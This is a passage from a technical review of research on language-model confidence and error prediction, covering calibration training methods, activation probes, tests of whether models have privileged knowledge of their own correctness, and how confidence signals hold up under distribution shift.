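| RLCR | 9.2% | 0.753 | 78.6% | 2.9% | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CALIBER | 2.8% | 0.806 | 78.0% | 2.2% | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. On the larger one, its lead in ECE was tiny, and RLCR ranked the answers slightly better. The 30B model that reported confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 2.3% and an AUROC near 0.5, so it behaved much like a wrapper that gives every answer the same confidence. Finlay and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method by its ECE and AUROC on these same 1,000 problems, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

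Swapping the two targets tested whether it matters which report is matched to which target. The swap raised the 30B model's ECE from 2.2% to 8.7% but lowered the 7B model's from 2.8% to 2.4%. The matched version still had the lower ECE at both sizes on all three datasets outside the training distribution. On those datasets, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two reports when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. This suggests that the model's reasoning provided some information about whether its answer was right, but not much.

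### Reading confidence from two reserved tokens

Fan and colleagues keep a single report after the answer but change how the model gives it. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both, which depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{low}})}}.$$

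Since this number isn't sampled, it can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can follow the exact gradient of the squared error. With a sampled number, training can use only the reward for the number that came up. Sampling also raises the average loss by the variance of the sampled number. If the model writes 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always reported 0.7. CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers, by giving more weight to attempts whose outcome differed from what the model's confidence had predicted.

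These results come from one training run per method on Qwen3-8B. DCPO is an earlier method that, like RLCR, trains the model to write its confidence as a number. The third row is a model trained only for correctness, with a separate output head that learned to predict whether each answer was right:

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
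| RLCR | 68.2% | 16.7% | 0.837 | 53.9% | 7.0% | 0.820 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 22.2% | 0.846 | 57.9% | 18.0% | 0.747 |
| Separate head | 70.2% | 10.6% | 0.902 | 59.9% | 12.5% | 0.832 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 9.4% | 0.933 | 61.4% | 5.2% | 0.869 |

CREDO scored best on every measure. But the separate head, which is close to an ordinary hidden-state probe, ranked answers better than both methods that trained the model to write its confidence. On mathematics, the head achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration without influencing how the model learned to answer. The ECE on mathematics was 26.2% when Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, and 25.1% when they kept the exact gradient but replaced the two tokens with an average over digit probabilities. CREDO therefore seems to need both the tokens and the gradient.

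The finer scale is itself useful for a gate because it allows more thresholds. In mathematics, CREDO's confidences allowed 372 and RLCR's allowed 15. With a threshold that released 80% of the answers, 96.2% of CREDO's released answers were right, compared with 91.0% of RLCR's, averaged over three training runs. Some of this difference comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

CREDO's training target averages the attempt's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) with the success rate across all eight attempts at the question. This makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidence towards the question's average success rate. If the model solves a question half the time and a particular attempt looks 90% likely to be right, the confidence that minimises the training loss is 0.73, not 0.9, by Fan and colleagues' formula. CALIBER avoids this by keeping the two quantities separate. No experiment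 has yet compared the two methods on the same model and data.

### What trained confidence tracks

Good calibration doesn't reveal which information the model based its confidence on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning. The test questions came from categories left out of the training, such as history and philosophy for the science set, eye medicine for the medical set, and easy multiplication for arithmetic.

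For each question they measured two properties of the frozen model. Its accuracy was the probability it gave to the right option. Its *output consistency* was how concentrated its probabilities were over the $M$ options, whether or not the favourite was right:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each. Its accuracy is 0.94 if that option is correct and 0.02 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.79 in both cases.

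They then added small adapter matrices and a linear readout to a copy of each model and trained the copy to predict the original's accuracy before the original answered. The training left the copies unable to answer questions, so the library would need the copy for the confidence and the original for the answer. Its predictor would therefore stay frozen.

Before training, the models' written percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the fitted readout had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different measures of confidence. The untrained instruction-following models also received plain text without their usual chat format, which may have made their percentages worse.

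Whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. On the medical test questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high on many questions where the original model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

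Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Easy multiplication closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas eye medicine is a separate subject. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the confidence again followed consistency. The further a test question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). The distance measure depends on a single text-embedding model and mixes differences between subjects with differences within them.

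The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on science and medicine, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the test questions, which suggests that the models had memorised which questions the original model got wrong.

The confidence could have tracked consistency simply because a readout at the end of the network picks up the logits, which already determine consistency. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained everything with the readout halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the confidence still tracked consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy almost disappeared.

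A well-trained copy can still follow consistency. Suppose the original gives one option 0.94 and each of the others 0.02 on a set of questions, and that this favourite is right 70% of the time. Average accuracy on those questions is $0.7\times0.94+0.3\times0.02\approx0.66$. A copy that can't tell which favourites are wrong minimises its squared error by predicting 0.66 for all of them. Those predictions would be well calibrated, but a gate couldn't use them to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. More training on the same subjects won't help unless the activations contain some information about which favourites are wrong.

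### Whether an untrained model uses its confidence

All of these methods add training, so they don't show whether an ordinary frozen model already has a confidence signal that affects what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-option factual questions. They first required each model to answer, and measured its confidence as the rescaled probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

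GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When a fifth option let it abstain, it did so on 56.6%, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. To check whether it was merely avoiding hard questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by the model's average accuracy over 20 more runs with the options shuffled. Confidence remained a strong predictor of abstention after they accounted for difficulty, which added little. The subject and wording of the question, and how easily a search could find relevant text, had about a tenth of the effect of confidence.

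GPT-4o did badly as a gate, though. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only 5.4 percentage points higher than when it had to answer all of them. A perfect ranking would have given 100% at that answer rate. The model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of 1,000 questions, so an external gate using them would probably have done much better than the model's own choice. The prompt may partly explain the poor result, because it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

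To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. It strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining on 25 of them and only weakly preferred it on the other 25. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these when its activations were unchanged. The abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, rose to 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

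An estimated 67% of this effect came from shifting probability from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is close to true by definition, because the model abstains when the abstain option is the most probable, so shifting probability away from that option almost has to account for fewer abstentions. The direction has a similar problem because of how it was built. It may represent the model's willingness to answer rather than its chance of being right. When the model answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%, so abstaining more often made its answers only slightly more accurate.

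In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. It abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the one that worked best.

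The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain, even after accounting for the option probabilities, though it was worse at predicting whether they were right. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in its probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. The same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. Gemma therefore acts on an internal signal that only weakly predicts whether it is right.

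### Neurons that regulate confidence and features for known names

Other researchers have looked for the components that carry such signals. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe *entropy neurons*, which change how spread out the next-token probabilities are with little effect on which token is most likely. Just before a language model computes its logits, it divides its activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. An entropy neuron makes the vector larger in directions that barely affect the logits directly, so the division shrinks the rest of the vector, and the logits with it. This flattens the next-token probabilities, as a higher temperature does.

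They also found neurons that push the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Training a model only to predict the next token can favour both kinds of neuron, because the loss penalises confident mistakes. This is evidence of built-in control over confidence, but the confidence is in the next token, which may belong to only one of several wordings of an answer.

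Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal more closely tied to what the model knows. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features were active for names of people or films that the model knew facts about, and others for names it didn't know. Strengthening these features could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, so the features probably existed before chat training put them to use in refusals.

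*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known names suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. The paper suggests that the model invents some answers when a name is familiar enough to switch off this default but the model lacks the fact in question. Recognising a name is at best a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. A confidence score based on name recognition would be the same for "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Who was Marie Curie's first landlord?"

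### Reliability or difficulty

A probe can predict errors well without any information about the specific answer being scored. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.77, slightly more than the probe reached in Kirin's strict test. Yet that score is no better than chance at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

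Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (standard error about 5 percentage points), so its score did not reflect puzzle difficulty alone. On another 1,164 puzzles, simple facts about the question combined with token confidence predicted errors across questions about as well as the activations did. The same-question comparison was inconclusive for school mathematics and for a second version of the model. A separate language model given the same 48 tokens also did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was visible in the text.

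A confidence that the model forms before answering, such as CALIBER's first report, has the same expected value for every answer to a question, so comparing those answers can't test it. Engineers can compare models instead. If one model is better at history and another at chemistry, a representation of each model's reliability should rank the two subjects in opposite orders, while a representation of general difficulty should rank them the same way in both. Engineers could also teach a model a single missing fact and check whether its confidence rises on the question about that fact but not on equally hard ones. To show that the model uses the signal, they would have to change it inside the network and find that the model abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Steering Gemma made it abstain more often, but with very little of this selectivity.

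Calling a wrapped predictor ignorant of its own reliability can therefore mean several things. Most language models weren't trained to represent their errors, but their activations may still contain information about those errors, and that information may affect whether they answer. Byrnes's oracle would be ignorant by design, but an ordinary chat model behind the library's gate may have its own gate, with a threshold that the librarians didn't choose and that rewording the prompt can change.

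## Whether an outside predictor can foresee a model's errors as well as the model can

A probe that predicts a model's errors from its activations may be using information that is also available outside the model. If a second model can predict the errors equally well from the question alone, the library can build its gate without access to the first model's weights. *Privileged knowledge* is information about a model's correctness that only its internal states contain.

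### The test and what equal scores can hide

Engineers test for privileged knowledge by training two predictors of a model's errors. One uses the model's own signals, such as its activations, and the other uses signals from elsewhere, such as a second model's activations on the same questions. Both learn from the same record of right and wrong answers, and the engineers compare their AUROCs on the same new questions.

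The comparison should also account for computation. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with equal or less computation. By this definition, a man who wakes up and learns whether he has a fever by reading a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it too. The researchers asked four language models whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models given the same text.

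One of the two models may simply be the better predictor. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences in training data could make a model look introspective for this reason. In a fairer design, each model predicts both its own errors and the other's.

Equal scores are hard to interpret too, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions:

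| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

A predictor that had no information about A but identified exactly which questions B gets right would have an AUROC of 0.76 for A's errors. A probe on A's activations would have privileged knowledge, but might reach only the same AUROC by detecting whether A has the relevant fact.

### Predictors trained on records of past answers

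*Generalized Correctness Models* applies the two-way design to large language models. The models answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the reference answers marked each response right or wrong, giving about 10,000 training examples per model. Predictors fine-tuned on these examples output yes or no, and their confidence is the probability of "yes". Some saw only the question, while others also saw the response.

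These are the AUROCs for two models of similar size:

| Errors predicted | Predictor sees | Qwen2.5-72B as predictor | Llama3-70B as predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B's | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B's | Question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B's | Question and response | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B's | Question and response | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every row, even for Llama's errors. It also does better on MMLU, so it can more often tell whether a response it sees is right. The pattern was similar among five smaller models without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. It predicted Mistral-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

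The paper concludes that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their correctness, though the question-only results are consistent with a small amount. In the table, the two models average 0.755 when predicting their own errors and 0.743 when predicting each other's. Averaging across both models cancels out differences in general ability. The same calculation gives advantages of 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. These differences have no error margins and may be noise. When the predictors also saw the response, they predicted the other model's errors better than their own.

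If models gain so little from predicting their own errors, one outside predictor can serve many models. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including its own. This predictor's average AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy trained only on that model's record (0.867 compared with 0.835). It also predicted the errors of Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

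Much of this skill has little to do with the particular model being judged. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor was probably mostly checking the answer against its own knowledge. Such checking is useful for a gate, but it can hide a small amount of privileged knowledge in the model being judged.

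### Testing on questions where the models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to remove the effect of shared difficulty. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested factual recall with Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (without its supporting documents), and mathematics with MATH and GSM1K. Each model read every question, and linear probes predicted whether a given model would answer correctly. The probes used only the reading model's activations at the last token of the question, which contain no information from the answer.

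On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. Gemma's own activations did better, but only on factual questions. They were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, so they may be more informative in general.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on the remaining questions, where one model was right and the other wrong.

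They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and restricted only the test to these ones. Retraining on these questions would have given the outside probe a shortcut. When the models disagree, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe on B's activations could learn to predict B's success and reverse the result, without any information about A. In the example with 100 questions, a perfect predictor of B's success has an AUROC of 0 for A's errors on the 20 disagreements, and reversing it gives 1. A gate could not use this shortcut, since nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on.

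On the disagreements, each model's own probe had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets. An extended version of the experiment added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. These are the AUROCs of each model's own probe minus those of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers:

| Errors predicted | Mintaka: all | Disagreements | TriviaQA: all | Disagreements | HotpotQA: all | Disagreements |
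| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

With the larger model included, the advantage on disagreements remained significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka.

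Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own probe closes. For example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.525 closes 5% of the distance to 1. For the three smaller models, the published figures imply that the own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, and below 0.6 even at the best layer, so the activations only weakly indicated which model was right.

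The outside probe is also at a disadvantage on these questions, because anything it has learned from B's activations about B's particular strengths makes its predictions about A worse. Part of the gap may come from this rather than from information about A in A's activations. That part would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, but of B's knowledge about itself rather than A's.

The advantage was close to zero in early layers and began to grow at about layers 10 to 15. This fits the idea that the advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact, though the experiment didn't change any activations to test this. Much of the probes' overall ability to predict errors came from the names and nouns in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of those words, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

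In mathematics, the models' own probes had no advantage. On MATH, they scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best outside probe on questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, outside probes often did better, although each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, whereas factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

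### Yes-or-no confidence from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each reply was a single "yes" or "no".

Models can give different replies even if they rank the questions identically. Suppose one model says "yes" to 80 of 100 questions and another says "yes" to 50, all among those 80. The ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.5, even though a single scale of difficulty with a different threshold for each model explains every reply. Moran and Whiting therefore used *tetrachoric correlation*, which assumes that each reply depends on whether a hidden continuous score is above the model's threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between these two models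 is 1.

On SQuAD factual questions with the supporting passages removed, one shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in the hidden scores. General knowledge and law also had a strong shared factor, but with more variation around it. The results for mathematics and programming are only exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

The shared scale matched actual difficulty only loosely, which limits its usefulness. On SQuAD, the shared confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with a similar factor for performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said "yes". Some of this fall is expected because removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Their claim that the relationship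 collapses on every benchmark is too strong. In one test on the MATH dataset, where models judged after a correct answer whether they had needed the extra context, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

They also tested whether the more confident of two models was more likely to be right on a given question. On SQuAD, the average relationship was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy. On MATH, it remained in that comparison, but mainly in pairs where only one model had been trained to reason. The reasoning models often worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it. A gate can use such a reply, but this saves little computation over letting the model answer.

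Other models' replies often predicted a model's correctness better than its own replies did. Moran and Whiting asked a representative model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of "yes" replies as a score. They compared this score with the average of one reply from every model. The group average predicted the representative model's correctness better in six of seven tests and practically tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group and 0.622 for the model itself.

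These results concern only the models' replies. A single "yes" doesn't show whether that reply was almost certain or about as likely as "no", and activations may contain information that never affects the reply. In an experiment cited by *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a probe on the activations at the words of the answer scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own verdict scored 0.74. Moran and Whiting's results are therefore compatible with the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. But the probe's higher score doesn't prove privileged knowledge, because an outside predictor might also reach 0.85.

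### Predicting behaviour is a different task

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from models trained to predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They trained other models on the same records of those answers and tested both groups on new datasets. Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model.

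In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions about itself then followed the new behaviour. They suggest that the model may compute its answer internally and then read off the requested property. The model's advantage in predicting itself did not extend to long outputs such as stories, or to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

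*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's explanations help another model predict its decisions. Eighteen models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. A second model then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieved. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%.

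A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than those written by other models that had made the same decision. Some models may have benefited from access to their own written reasoning. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points.

Predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it is right. After the election, the library's model could predict perfectly that it would name the old prime minister and still have no information that this answer was wrong. To predict its own correctness, a model needs information about how its answer compares with the facts, which it can't get by simulating the answer.

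Even the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models saw the exact test questions, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", they did about as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning, which Binder and colleagues had also used, improved narrow self-predictions but changed the behaviour being predicted. The findings may conflict because a model can compute its answer to one prompt in a single pass, but not a rate over many situations.

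One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests concerned correctness, measured as accuracy on different MMLU subjects. Models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.43 with their actual accuracy, while the average accuracy of the other models correlated at 0.83. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model. The library could therefore learn most of what it needs about a model's weak subjects from other models' results, although the test did not examine predictions about individual questions within a subject.

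### Gates that need no access to the model

A gate based on past answers can work without access to the model's internals. It needs a record of questions and graded answers, and it can detect hard questions, subjects the model is weak in, and problems whose structure makes mistakes likely. For mathematics, current evidence gives no reason to think that a gate would do better with the model's own activations than with another model's.

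If the library has no marked answers, a second model can still check the text of an answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes to measure how surprising the second model finds the first model's answer. If the second model gives the answer's $T$ tokens the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, its *perplexity* is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

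A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.2, while one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. The gate withholds answers with high perplexity. Computing the perplexity takes one pass through the second model, and the gate can flag an error even when the first model gave its answer a probability near 1. The gate fails when both models give high probability to the same wrong answer. It can also reject a correct answer that has unusual wording or that the second model hasn't learned.

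Outside gates are most likely to lack information about factual errors specific to one model. Suppose the library's model was trained on part of a local newspaper's archive and the outside model was not. Past answers would show that the library's model is fairly good at local history, but not which stories it has memorized. The library model's activations might contain some information about which ones.

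The loss over all questions is probably small. In the example with 100 questions, AUROC compares 70 right answers with 30 wrong ones, or 2,100 pairs. The models disagree on both questions in only 100 of these pairs. An advantage of 0.03 on those pairs alone would raise the overall AUROC by about 0.001.

The loss matters more for deferral between two models, which depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on a model's own activations did better than outside predictors on these questions but were still close to chance, so even full access to both models would have improved the library's choices only slightly.

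## External and internal confidence compared under distribution shift

Earlier sections showed that a change in the questions can make rescaled confidence inaccurate, weaken the ranking that a gate relies on and reduce the coverage of conformal sets. Most of those wrappers used only the model's outputs. Internal confidence, which a probe reads or the model learns to state, can draw on more information, but it requires fitting more parameters to the old data. Five studies from 2026 help show whether the extra information or the extra fitting matters more when the data change.

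### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares both kinds of confidence using the same model, questions, labelled examples and amount of computation. Otherwise, differences in the results can come from something other than the confidence. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on everything and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 20%. If extra training raises its accuracy to 75%, its ECE falls to 5% even though its confidence hasn't changed. A probe fitted on thousands of labelled answers also has an advantage over a score that uses none, and a score based on ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as one based on a single answer.

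A study also needs to report ranking, calibration and the error rate at a fixed threshold separately, because a shift can worsen one without affecting another. If every score drops by 0.2, the AUROC stays the same, but a gate with a threshold of 0.8 releases almost nothing. None of the five studies meets all of these conditions.

### Code models in new languages and on new tasks

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared six predictors on two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No", without written reasoning. The researchers ran tests to find out which programs worked. The predictors' main task was to tell whether the model's verdict was right, and the paper measured only ranking.

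Four of the six predictors apply to verdicts. *Output confidence* is the probability of the verdict. The *full probe* is an ordinary linear probe on one layer, just before the verdict. The other two use only a six-dimensional part of those activations, which the researchers located by intervention. They ran the model on two programs, copied part of the activations from the source run into the base run, and adjusted the choice of part until the base run gave the source's verdict. If the six columns of $R$ are the chosen directions, the new activations are

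$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The *subspace probe* is trained to predict the verdict from the six numbers $R^{\top}h$, and its confidence is the distance of its output from 0.5. *Counterfactual simulation* copies a program's six numbers into 16 stored runs and averages the resulting probabilities of the program's verdict. Huang and colleagues had earlier found such methods robust under shift on natural-language tasks.

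To test a change of language, Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on the other two languages. No problem appeared in both fitting and testing. These are the average AUROCs for verdicts:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder: same language | New language | gpt-oss: same language | New language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
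| Full probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Subspace probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the subspace probe kept most of its lead over output confidence, while the full probe lost most of its lead. Across the six language pairs, the subspace probe beat the better of output confidence and the full probe by an average of 0.042, with a 95% margin of 0.021. On gpt-oss, all three trained predictors dropped by between 0.07 and 0.12, and neither subspace-based method was significantly better than the full probe. All three still ranked gpt-oss's verdicts at least 0.11 better than output confidence did.

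The AUROC of output confidence barely changed, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The method fits only a temperature, and both columns average over the same three test languages, so the two figures could hardly differ. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC varied by language, from about 0.61 on Python to 0.69 on Java. For gpt-oss, it was stable across languages but only slightly better than guessing.

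Performance fell further when the benchmark changed. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic contest problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. When Campos and colleagues fitted Qwen3-Coder's predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, the three trained methods' scores fell from 0.69–0.74 to 0.453–0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Output confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.552.

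On BigCodeBench, output confidence scored only 0.555 even with a temperature chosen on that benchmark, so its drop came from the new tasks rather than an outdated fit. The full probe scored 0.480 there when fitted on LiveCodeBench and 0.639 when refitted on BigCodeBench, so most of its drop came from the transfer. When the methods were fitted on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the full probe scored 0.516, the subspace probe 0.695 and output confidence 0.669. For gpt-oss, no method exceeded 0.61 in either direction.

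Having few inputs does not by itself explain the subspace probe's advantage on Qwen3-Coder. In new languages, probes on random six-dimensional subspaces had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61, while probes on the learned subspaces had 0.70 to 0.75. But a subspace that controls the verdict may not show whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six subspace coordinates produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those coordinates did no better than a probe on random directions.

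### What a stable AUROC leaves out

The AUROCs in the table pool programs from every problem, so a predictor can score well just by recognising the problems that the model tends to judge badly. With 150 problems and five right and five wrong verdicts on each, only 0.7% of right–wrong pairs come from the same problem.

Campos and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong verdicts on the same problem. In new languages, all three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 on this measure, so the subspace probe's lead disappeared. On gpt-oss, the full probe scored 0.652 and the subspace probe 0.576.

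The pattern was similar for predicting whether the program itself worked. In new languages, every method had a pooled AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.891 in the language it was fitted on, compared with 0.886 for a probe also given the program. A score based only on the question could help the library decide which questions need a librarian, but it couldn't choose the best of ten drafts.

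This emphasis on hard problems may explain why predictions about programs degraded less than predictions about verdicts when the benchmark changed. For Qwen3-Coder's programs on BigCodeBench, predictors fitted on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.580 to 0.656, close to the 0.590 to 0.688 of predictors fitted on BigCodeBench itself. The subspace methods had no significant advantage on this task.

A stable AUROC also doesn't show that an old threshold still works. In one of the study's data splits, 41.7% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed the tests, but only 24.0% of its C++ programs did. Suppose a gate releases 60% of working programs and 10% of failing ones in both languages. It separates the two groups equally well in each, but 19% of the released Python programs fail, compared with 35% of the released C++ programs. The C++ error rate is higher because a larger share of the C++ programs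 were failing before the gate was applied.

### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking, probability error and the error rate at fixed thresholds on the same answers. A frozen Qwen3-14B answered factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that supplies no documents. Two wrappers then scored each answer.

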